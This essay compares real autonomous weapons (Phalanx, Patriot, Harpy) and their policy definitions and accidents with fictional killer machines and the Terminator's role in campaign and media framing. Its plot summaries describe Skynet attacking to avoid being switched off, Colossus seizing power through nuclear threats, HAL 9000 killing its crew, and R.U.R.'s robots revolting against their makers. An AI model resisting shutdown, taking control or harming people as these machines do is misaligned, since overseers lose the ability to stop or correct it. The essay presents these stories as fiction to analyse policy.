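# Autonomous weapons in service and in fiction: what armed forces buy, what films show, and how the difference affects policy

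## What an autonomous weapon is and what fiction shows

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that can pick a target and attack it without any further human decision after a person switches it on. Navies have used such weapons since the 1980s, chiefly guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and armed forces now buy drones with some of the same ability. Diplomats have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and campaigners who want a ban call them killer robots. Fiction took up the subject much earlier. The killer machine of stage and film thinks, wants something and turns on its makers, and critics often complain that this image misleads the public and distorts policy. Whether they are right depends partly on how much real autonomous weapons differ from fictional ones.

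### The definitions in use

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, can "select and engage" (choose and attack) targets "without further intervention by an operator". The directive updates a 2012 policy that Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the world's first on the subject. Horowitz is a political scientist who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the policy in 2023. The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023), a campaigning organisation, noted that the new version dropped "human". The change seems to matter little, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum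 of 5 June 2026 ordered a further update within 90 days.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla, not a model of tank. Under the Department of Defense directive, the weapon can still find and track candidates, rank the targets its operator has chosen, time the shot and guide itself over the final stretch. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous when an operator sends it against four tanks he has just seen on a road. The same drone, with no change to its hardware, is autonomous when he sends it to attack any tank of that model within ten kilometres.

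The boundary is less clear once the targets move. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical swarm of drones flying toward a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for tanks that presumably belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the operator or the drones selected those targets, and the directive does not settle the question.

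The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and wants new treaty rules on these weapons, uses a definition with nearly the same core. ICRC (2026) describes weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect a match with a "generalized target profile", such as the radar emissions of an air-defence battery. Its user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where. This unpredictability is a large part of the ICRC's objection to such weapons.

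A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) drafts possible treaty language under the CCW in Geneva. Its *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) covers a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the parameters of its targets beforehand, or if its users employ it only to destroy objects. This is a working text, and states have yet to agree on any definition. The document list of UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, includes a newer version from June 2026.

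None of these definitions requires a weapon to be intelligent. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that the American categories depend on the human operator's role, not on technological sophistication. A buried mine, which explodes under anything heavy enough, nearly fits the ICRC's description, though the Pentagon's directive explicitly excludes mines.

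### In, on and out of the loop

Another vocabulary sorts weapons by a person's place in the loop, the engineers' term for the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, as when a pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a missile that homes in on it. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects warships, works this way when too many missiles are coming in for the crew to track and the operator switches it to automatic. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. Horowitz's example is a future air-to-air missile that flies beyond radio contact, turns on its seeker, and uses image-recognition software to find an aircraft to destroy.

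The loop terms do not exactly match the official ones. The Congressional Research Service pairs "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "out of the loop" with autonomous ones, and treats supervised weapons separately. Under the directive, however, a supervised weapon is still autonomous, because it can select and engage targets without its operator, who can only override it. The directive therefore puts a gun supervised by a sailor in the same category as a missile that nobody can recall.

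The operator's role also depends as much on orders as on engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each target. Horowitz would stop using the word "loop" altogether because he thinks it suggests constant supervision, which even conventional weapons do not have. The word does not appear in the directive, and he says the omission was deliberate.

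### Judgment and control

Views differ on how much the person must do. American policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Campaigners and many states want "meaningful human control". People often use the two phrases as if they meant the same thing.

The term "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, explains that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. In a separate note on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that, in practice, a person must assess the circumstances and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then act by itself.

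"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition. ICRC (2021) reported broad agreement among experts that human control must remain, whether called meaningful, appropriate or effective, but much less clarity about its type and degree. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* sets out the stricter reading, under which human input at earlier stages cannot replace control while the weapon is in use. On that reading, militaries might have to build weapons that work at human speed.

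Horowitz thinks human judgment is present in his missile example because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator launched the missile. But the missile fails a strict reading of human control, because nobody can control it when it finds its target aircraft. The US government objects that this reading is too demanding. Horowitz argues that many precision-guided weapons already in service would also fail it, as would unguided ones.

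That objection holds for stopping the weapon, since no gunner can call back a shell. It is weaker on predicting what the weapon will hit, because a gunner knows roughly where the shell will land, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon may know only the description its target will match. How much this matters depends on the target and the place. Horowitz himself expects autonomy to work better against ships and aircraft than against individual people, whom a machine would have to recognise as combatants.

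Either standard has to take effect during the ordinary process of buying a weapon. In the United States, an armed service first sets a requirement, which states what the weapon must do and under what conditions. Companies and government laboratories then experiment with prototypes. Formal development begins once the design is mature enough, and for the largest programmes this decision point is called Milestone B. Testers check whether the weapon meets its specification, and later whether troops can use it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Lawyers review whether buying it is consistent with domestic and international law, above all the law of war. Contracts run alongside these stages, typically one for development and a later one for production. The Department of Defense directive defines fielding as making the weapon available for operations rather than tests or exercises.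 Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo that aims to reform the lengthy approvals for counter-drone weapons.

### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Much of the confusion about autonomous weapons starts with the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for systems that "operate without human intervention, based on interaction with their environment" (ICRC, 2019), which includes robot vacuum cleaners. In ordinary speech, an autonomous person or province is self-governing, and the word implies a will of one's own.

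Bareis and Bächle argue in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that when engineers talk of independence and self-governance, they make it easy to confuse technical autonomy with the autonomy of a moral agent, and so to credit machines with moral responsibility. Diplomats have confused the two as well. A German paper for the 2018 Geneva talks made self-awareness a condition of autonomy, which Bareis and Bächle call absurd.

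The mistake can also give people false reassurance. *Rise of the killer robots* (Krause, 2021) rightly describes *Terminator 2* as a story that equates autonomy with consciousness and bad intent. It also tells readers that fully autonomous systems "of this kind" are not on the horizon. That was true of conscious androids, but as Just Security points out, Israel's Harpy, a drone that could detect and destroy radar emitters by the early 1990s, arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon decades earlier. Someone who learns only that terminators do not exist may well conclude that autonomous weapons do not exist either. The ICRC tries to prevent that inference in its public material, where it stresses that these weapons are "not a work of science fiction from a distant dystopian future".

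### The usual fictional machine, and some unusual ones

The stock machine in fiction has humanlike general intelligence, its own intentions and a body, and it revolts. *R.U.R.* (1920), the Czech play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot", has all four features. Čapek's robots are artificial people made of synthetic flesh. A factory sells them as cheap workers, and governments use them as soldiers. After one of the factory's scientists alters some of them to be more human, they organise and kill everyone except one man who still works with his hands. James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) divides these features between a military computer network that decides to exterminate humanity and the human-shaped killer it sends.

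Bareis and Bächle group the Terminator with HAL 9000, the spaceship computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They claim that such portrayals shape public and political perceptions of autonomous weapons, but they do not measure this influence.

The machine in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is a computer without a robot body. The American government gives it control of the country's nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that no enemy can tamper with it. Colossus links up with its Soviet counterpart, and together they threaten to destroy cities unless humanity obeys. Colossus is as intelligent and wilful as any machine in the genre, but its makers made it impossible to switch off, for security reasons that seemed good to them. It takes power in the name of the task they gave it, preventing war.

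ED-209, the two-legged police robot in *RoboCop* (1987), still has a body, but it has no grievance and no plan. At a boardroom demonstration, an executive points a pistol at it, as instructed. The robot orders him to drop the weapon, and he does. It fails to register that he has complied and shoots him while technicians try to shut it down. *RoboCop* is also the only one of these stories that deals much with how weapons are bought. The executive behind the project later complains that he had a guaranteed military sale, with years of spare parts to follow, and that nobody cared whether the robot worked.

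In "Metalhead", a 2017 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a four-legged robot hunts a woman across open country after she and two companions break into a warehouse. The robot is resourceful but never speaks. Viewers do not learn who built it or whether it has disobeyed anyone, so it may be doing exactly what its owner bought it to do.

### Five points of comparison

Five questions make it possible to set a story beside a weapon without arguing over the word "autonomous" each time.

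| Question | The usual fictional machine | A weapon under the US definition |
|---|---|---|
| What does the machine decide? | Whether to kill, whom, and to what end | Which object to attack, and when, within the task people gave it |
| What form does it take? | Most often a humanlike body | A gun, missile, drone or vehicle |
| Who can stop it? | Nobody, because it resists | An operator, if the design and the radio link allow it |
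| How does it fail? | It turns on its makers | It hits something its users did not intend |
| Who answers for it? | The machine, as the villain | The people who authorised and operated it |

Military policy and fiction have more similar concerns about failure than they seem to. The Department of Defense directive attributes failures to causes such as human error, coding mistakes, jamming and decoys, and does not list rebellion. But it also requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", and the Pentagon's principles for AI call for the ability to deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. Both provisions address a more sober version of a worry that Čapek's audience would have recognised.

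Responsibility is harder to assign. Horowitz holds that the commander who authorised the mission remains accountable for what an autonomous aircraft does on it. That is convincing when the weapon does what the commander expected. But in the case of the scattered tanks, where the drones go on to attack in breach of the law of war, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether the commander who approved the original target would bear any responsibility.

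## Phalanx, Patriot and Harpy: machines choosing targets since the 1980s

In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with missiles that flew low over the water, and other navies began to doubt that their crews could react to such an attack in time. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) traces the American Phalanx gun to that sinking. Phalanx entered service in 1980 on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, and by early 2007 about 900 had gone to 22 navies. The US Army fielded its Patriot missile system in 1984, and Israel had its Harpy drone by the early 1990s; like Phalanx, both can attack a target that no person has chosen.

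### How Phalanx works

Phalanx is a six-barrelled gun with its own radars and computer on a single mount. It finds, assesses and tracks targets without the separate equipment that many other ship-defence guns depend on.

Phalanx's search radar scans the sky from the horizon upwards, and its computer calculates the speed and path of whatever the radar detects. Air-defence systems generally identify threats by these two measurements, as Bode and Watts explain, so an object flying fast toward the ship is likely to be treated as a threat. Under automatic control, the version that entered service in 1988 ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and engages at 3,600 metres. A second radar tracks the chosen target while the gun fires 3,000 rounds a minute, or 4,500 in later models.

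The radar also tracks the outgoing rounds. The computer measures how far they miss the target and corrects the aim until they hit it, a method that Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* calls closed-loop spotting. The computer then assesses whether the gun has destroyed the target, ceases fire, and turns to the next threat. Stopping promptly matters because a full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts only about 20 seconds at the highest rate of fire.

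The crew's main decision is when to switch the Phalanx gun to automatic. From then on, the software chooses which objects to shoot at and when. Early mounts needed three sailors, but later ones may have a single person at a monitoring station, who can still stop the gun.

### What the timing leaves for a person

The curve of the earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until the missile is fairly close. The maximum detection distance in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's and missile's heights in metres. For a radar 16 metres above the water and a missile at 4 metres, that gives 4.1 × (4 + 2), or about 25 kilometres. The table shows how long the ship then has before impact.

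| Distance from the ship | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km: radar first sees the missile | 83 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 9.1 km: Phalanx ranks threats | 30 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 3.6 km: Phalanx engages | 12 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 1.5 km: the gun's maximum effective range | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |

The slower missile flies at a little below the speed of sound, close to the 605 knots (about 310 metres a second) that *USS Jarrett*, an encyclopedia article on an American frigate, gives for an Iraqi missile fired at the battleship USS Missouri in 1991. The faster missile flies at about two and a half times the speed of sound.

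A trained officer could approve a shot within 83 seconds, and perhaps within 29, if the radar picks up the missile at once and nothing about it is ambiguous. But the gun cannot use most of that time, because its rounds are effective only over the last 1.5 kilometres. At 3,000 rounds a minute, it can fire about 250 rounds at the slower missile over that distance and fewer than 100 at the faster one. An operator who took two seconds to confirm the faster missile at that range would have no time left to fire. If several missiles arrive together, the gun has to divide those seconds among them.

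A sailor has time to approve a Phalanx shot only while the missile is still far away. Approval that early amounts to permission to shoot the object if it keeps coming, which is not very different from switching on the automatic mode. Stopping the gun in time is also hard. It fires at least 50 rounds a second, so if a sailor takes one second to notice a mistake and react, at least 50 rounds have already been fired. The decisions people can make well are when to allow automatic fire and how to keep friendly ships and aircraft out of the way while it is on.

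### Failures at sea

Phalanx did not fire when an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987. The attack killed 37 sailors and was the worst disaster involving a ship with Phalanx. The crew had put the gun in "standby mode" about a minute before the first impact, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. A lookout reported the incoming missile, but nobody passed the report on to the officer who needed it.

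On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was escorting the battleship Missouri with her Phalanx set to engage automatically. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* reports that the crew of a British destroyer saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned of a missile. The Missouri released chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. Jarrett's Phalanx locked on to the chaff and fired, with the Missouri behind it. *USS Jarrett* instead places the accident during a real missile attack earlier that day, and says four rounds hit the Missouri without injuring anyone.

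On 4 June 1996 a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder during an exercise in the Pacific. The aircraft was towing a practice target, as The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* explains. Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer picked them up. Japanese investigators blamed the gunnery officer and the captain, as The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported.

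Both Phalanx accidents of the 1990s could have happened without the gun malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. Chaff is designed to look like a target on radar, and an aircraft towing a practice target is necessarily near something the gun is supposed to hit.

### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot is a much larger system, with a radar, a control station for two operators, and launchers whose missiles can destroy aircraft and ballistic missiles. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience in air defence, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the attack, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

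An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to destroy Soviet nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have intercepted missiles at the edge of space during a nuclear war, where few friendly objects would be at risk and hesitation might mean losing a city. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly planes also fly. Hawley's early studies found that its algorithms were too "brittle", meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly, and crews were at first instructed not to use automatic mode. The Army kept the mode because it was available and might be useful in a Cold War emergency.

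In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles were too fast for semi-automatic operation. Official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scuds launched at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those launched at Israel. A congressional report found that the true figure was below 9 per cent. One Scud struck an American barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, attributes Patriot's failure to intercept it to a timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

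The Army nevertheless came to trust the automatic mode and reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews, mistakenly assuming that more automation requires less skill. Hawley had described the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper. Twelve years later, an Army investigator told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong with Patriot in Iraq.

### The shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003 (23 March in Kuwait), a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed its two crew. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The computer's criteria covered all such missiles in the world, far more than Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado matched them as it descended toward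 its base. Its transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded a second set of identification codes, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew launched the missile, which means people approved the attack. Their approval added little protection because almost everything they knew about the target came from the computer that had misidentified it.

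On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it, but nobody died.

By then commanders had changed the procedure, leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby so that somebody would have to take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. *Machine Failing* calls these "ghost tracks" and explains that Patriot radars could create them when several worked close together. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He wanted only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. Near the expected intercept, the missile switched on its seeker to look for the ballistic missile, but found an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

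An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel's summary of its inquiry, found that the electronic system for telling friend from foe had "performed very poorly". Earlier exercises had shown the same weakness, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The panel also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and had certainly stopped eight.

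Those nine missiles flew among some 41,000 allied sorties. With about 60 Patriot units in the area, the possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so even a very low error rate could produce a few fatal mistakes. Real targets were so rare that those few mistakes made up a large share of Patriot's engagements. Two of the eleven, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gives 25 per cent because it also counts the F-16 encounter. A small test with a realistic number of enemy missiles but few friendly aircraft could easily miss this problem.

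*Machine Failing* attributes the Army's failure to fix known faults to the way it bought the software. The Army and the contractor, Raytheon, set the requirements early and brought in operators near the end, when changing the basic design was slow and expensive. Hawley says training improved after 2003 and instructors now teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But similar mistakes were still occurring in tests when he wrote in 2017, especially when events departed from the script.

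### Harpy

Harpy is a loitering munition that attacks radars. Its crew sends it to an area where they expect enemy air defences. The drone flies over the area searching for certain kinds of radar signal, and when it detects one, it dives on the source and explodes. Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of its first policy on autonomous weapons, stresses in *Army of None* that Harpy does this "without asking permission". Israel has sold Harpy to a handful of countries, and China has copied it.

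A pilot who fires an ordinary anti-radiation missile usually has a particular radar in mind, whereas Harpy's users need to choose only where and when to search and for what sort of signal. Scharre therefore puts Harpy in a different class from the supervised defensive weapons that more than thirty countries had when he wrote. Phalanx engages objects flying at the ship, and their approach is some evidence of hostile intent. Harpy searches for a radar signal, which does not show who is near the transmitter.

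Harpy's task of finding military radars is technically fairly simple, because a receiver can recognise a radar's signal without any other information about the scene. Drones guided by machine vision have a much harder task, since they must pick out a vehicle that isn't transmitting against a cluttered background.

### Did the operators have control?

Bode and Watts, who study international relations, catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined in detail four systems, including Patriot, that had shot down the wrong aircraft. They conclude that human control over individual attacks had in some situations become "meaningless". They argue that meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, to know what is happening around them, and to be able to question the computer's output. The crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all of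 these. The general who asked for Hawley's inquiry described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bode and Watts add that automation itself makes the remaining work harder, because people who only monitor a machine lose practice and concentration.

Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences use lethal fire, but it has never defined the phrase. Hawley found that officials considered the requirement met with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. Bode and Watts fear that decades of such practice have lowered the standard for what counts as human control, and that a future treaty could end up approving that lower standard.

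Horowitz, by contrast, writes that Phalanx has worked safely for decades and that in 2023–25 it helped protect American ships in the Red Sea from missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen. As in his example of the air-to-air missile, he counts the decision to use the weapon as human judgment. "Safely" is too generous, given the accidents involving the Missouri and the Intruder in the 1990s. But neither accident killed anyone, and together they are a small harm to accept from a gun that so many navies have relied on to stop missiles.

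Much of this disagreement is about what a person has to judge. Horowitz asks whether someone responsible decided to use the weapon, while Bode and Watts ask whether that person could have assessed the particular target. With Phalanx, the second kind of judgment is mostly missing, but this usually does little harm because few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at 300 metres a second. The same arrangement was far more dangerous over Iraq in 2003, because most of what flew past a Patriot battery was friendly. The value of a decision made in advance depends largely on how well the commander can predict what will come within range.

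Bode and Watts chose the four cases in *Meaning-less Human Control* because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often operators stopped mistaken attacks. In one of them, Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, and Bode and Watts think the missile system was probably in manual mode. That case supports their claim that a hurried human decision may offer little protection, but it is weaker evidence that automation caused the problem.

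People have made similar mistakes with less automatic weapons. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after several of them reported that the climbing aircraft was descending. On 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American F/A-18 for a Houthi cruise missile and shot it down, as The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the crew also fired at a second F/A-18 within about a minute and missed. Gettysburg's crew used SM-2 missiles, which have a much longer range than Phalanx, so the error is not explained by having only the few seconds available in a last-ditch defence.

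Hawley comes closest to a middle position. He doubts that a person can reliably supervise a fast automatic system, but he does not want to abolish such systems. Operators who checked everything would be overwhelmed by many ballistic missiles at once. After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. That made another mistake less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, and Hawley says the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight. He would rather give crews much more practice in difficult cases, so that they know when to distrust the machine.

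The Defense Science Board had expected Patriot to turn gradually into a successor system by about 2015. That did not happen, and both Patriot and Phalanx were still in service in 2026.

### Narrow weapons and a quiet debate

Navies bought Phalanx for one job, stopping missiles that had got past a ship's other defenses. The 1991 Los Angeles Times diagram *Shielding U.S. Warships* shows the gun covering the last mile, closer to the ship than the chaff and electronic jamming. This job is relatively simple to automate because the targets are fast and come toward the ship, and the surrounding sea is comparatively empty. Electronics of the 1970s could do it, but they were far from able to tell a soldier from a farmer. Harpy's makers likewise chose a target that can be identified by the signal it emits. Patriot's problems began when the Army took a mode meant for one narrow job and used it in a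 much more crowded sky.

In 2004 the US Army's chief of staff asked for a better defence against mortars and rockets in Iraq, and the first two land-based versions of Phalanx arrived there in May 2005. Rounds that miss their target at sea fall into the water, but on land they might fall on a town, so the Army's version fires explosive rounds that self-destruct in the air.

These weapons are common. Bode and Watts count at least 89 armed forces with air-defence systems, though not all of those systems can fire automatically. Yet people rarely mean these weapons when they talk about killer robots. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty, considered Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome in a 2020 document that Bode and Watts discuss. It noted that they work within tight limits, shoot at munitions and not people, and allow a human override, and so "seem to function within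 the bounds of meaningful human control". The distinction is reasonable, and probably useful to a campaign that needs the support of states whose ships carry such guns, but it leaves the autonomous weapons with the longest record of use out of the debate. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar exception by exempting weapons that defend ships and bases from its extra senior review.

Governments can also define autonomous weapons so narrowly that existing systems don't count. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, told the British Parliament that Britain had used a stricter definition than the Red Cross, one that required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Phalanx cannot do this, so Britain could say that it had no lethal autonomous weapons and no plans to develop any, while its navy fitted Phalanx to new destroyers. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*,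 urged the government to adopt a definition closer to the American one and to acknowledge that weapons with autonomous functions were already widely used.

Appearance may matter too, although nobody in this debate has measured its effect. Phalanx has no face or legs and is bolted to the deck. A tall white dome above the gun houses the radars, and *CIWS Phalanx Tests*, a page on a naval history site, records that American sailors affectionately call the weapon R2-D2, after the helpful robot in *Star Wars*.

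## The Terminator films in campaigns, news and diplomacy

When journalists, campaigners and officials argue about autonomous weapons, the film robot they usually bring up is the Terminator. James Cameron introduced it as a killer in *The Terminator* (1984) and brought it back as a bodyguard in *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). Critics accuse opponents of autonomous weapons of using these films to frighten people, but the opponents say they have tried for years to distance themselves from the films.

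### What the first two films contain

Skynet, the villain of both films, is a computer network that runs America's nuclear defences. *Terminator 2* explains how the Pentagon came to buy it. A company called Cyberdyne supplies computers that let stealth bombers fly without crews, the bombers perform perfectly, and Congress votes money for Skynet. The network goes into service in August 1997, learns fast and becomes self-aware within weeks. When its frightened operators try to switch it off, it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia's counterattack will kill its enemies in America.

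*The Terminator* opens in Los Angeles in 2029. Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* describes the scene, in which robot tanks crush skulls while small human figures run for cover. The human resistance is close to winning, so Skynet sends a Terminator, a metal skeleton under living flesh, back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor, whose son will lead the resistance. The war destroyed most records, and the machine has only her name and city. It finds the Sarah Connors in a telephone directory and begins killing them in order. It kills two strangers and also Sarah's flatmate, whom it mistakes for her even though it is far more intelligent than any weapon in service. Skynet chose the purpose of the mission, but the Terminator attacks whoever fits a description, much as autonomous weapons do in the ICRC's account.

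In the second film the resistance captures a Terminator of the same model, reprograms it and sends it back to protect Sarah's ten-year-old son, John. It has to obey John, who makes it swear not to kill anyone. It then shoots a guard in the legs, and later fires a machine gun at rows of police cars without killing any officers. At the end it disobeys John's order to stay and insists on being destroyed so that nobody can copy its components.

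In a 2013 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter called this protector perhaps the best example of a "good killer robot". She also listed R2-D2 and the android officer Data from *Star Trek*. She was answering the writer Joshua Foust, who had argued that American science fiction was part of the reason people feared autonomous weapons. Carpenter thought this didn't explain why only murderous robots had become politically important, since Hollywood offered both kinds. One reader replied that the good robots are often good only because they kill bad ones, which still suggests that building killer robots is a mistake. This fits *Terminator 2*, where the heroes also destroy Cyberdyne's research.

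### How the campaign got its name

Carpenter later interviewed campaigners against autonomous weapons and observed their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). Her shorter article for Good Authority, *The SkyNet factor* (2014), gives much of the history. Journalists were already using the Terminator in reports on military robots in 2007. Two years later a group of scientists and philosophers, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, began to press for limits and asked established disarmament organisations for help. The organisations refused because they worried that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood fears.

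If the campaigners remembered their reasons correctly, fiction affected policy at this point by helping to delay the campaign. The usual complaint is the opposite, that films created the demand for a ban.

The coalition formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, led by Human Rights Watch. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, explained the name by citing advice from *Game of Thrones* that if someone calls you a name, you should make it your armour. He thought science fiction was an obvious subject that people avoided mentioning. Campaigners who raised it at the start could then drop it and talk about the real world.

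The campaign used different words for different audiences. Campaigners wrote "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary people understood the term. In reports and meetings with governments, they referred to "fully autonomous weapons" and discussed whether a machine could tell civilians from soldiers. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Mary Wareham, the coordinator, pointed out that they had said in their first press release that they were not talking about the Terminator, and blamed journalists for the "silly headlines".

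Many such headlines appeared in May 2014, when delegates from 87 countries met in Geneva to hear seventeen experts discuss the weapons. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots" with a still from *RoboCop*. Reuters used a picture from *The Terminator*, and a few outlets used the Cylons, the robots of *Battlestar Galactica*. According to Carpenter, no campaigner mentioned the Terminator or RoboCop from the floor of the meeting. The speakers who brought up science fiction favoured the weapons and wanted to dismiss the campaign as hype. One expert, Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, began his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and said he would be "objective" rather than "demonizing" the weapons.

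Editors still compare military technology to the Terminator films. Responsible Statecraft (2022) put a Terminator headline on an article about drones that would hunt people by characteristics such as skin colour. SKEMA's *Can The Terminator follow the laws of war?* (2025) uses the film to introduce a legal question, but the film is a slightly poor fit. The protector of *Terminator 2* probably could follow the laws of war, since it understands orders and can see who is a threat, whereas lawyers worry about real weapons because those weapons understand so little. Scientific American's comparison is closer to the plot, because its article calls for laws to keep people in nuclear decisions, and Skynet starts a nuclear war after the Pentagon has removed people from those decisions.

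### Who was frightening whom

In a 2014 article, Carpenter rejects four common claims about the campaign, which she calls myths: that campaigners were reacting to Hollywood, that the name "killer robots" first drew the press, that the campaign built its case on images of robot uprisings, and that such images explain why the public dislikes the weapons. Against the last claim, she cites a national survey in which having seen *The Terminator* made no significant difference.

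Her evidence about the campaign's origins is good. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who co-founded the scientists' committee, told reporters in 2008 that he saw no way for autonomous robots to tell combatants from other people. Article 36, the first organisation to call for a ban, compared the weapons with munitions that explode when a victim comes near, and neither this argument nor Sharkey's depends on a film.

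Carpenter's account of the campaign's later restraint relies more on what campaigners told her, and they had good reason to present themselves as sober. Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* discusses a satirical video about autonomous weapons that uses clips from *Terminator 2*. Tom Malinowski, a former Washington director of Human Rights Watch, made the video in a personal capacity, so it does not contradict her claim about official material, but few viewers would have noticed the distinction.

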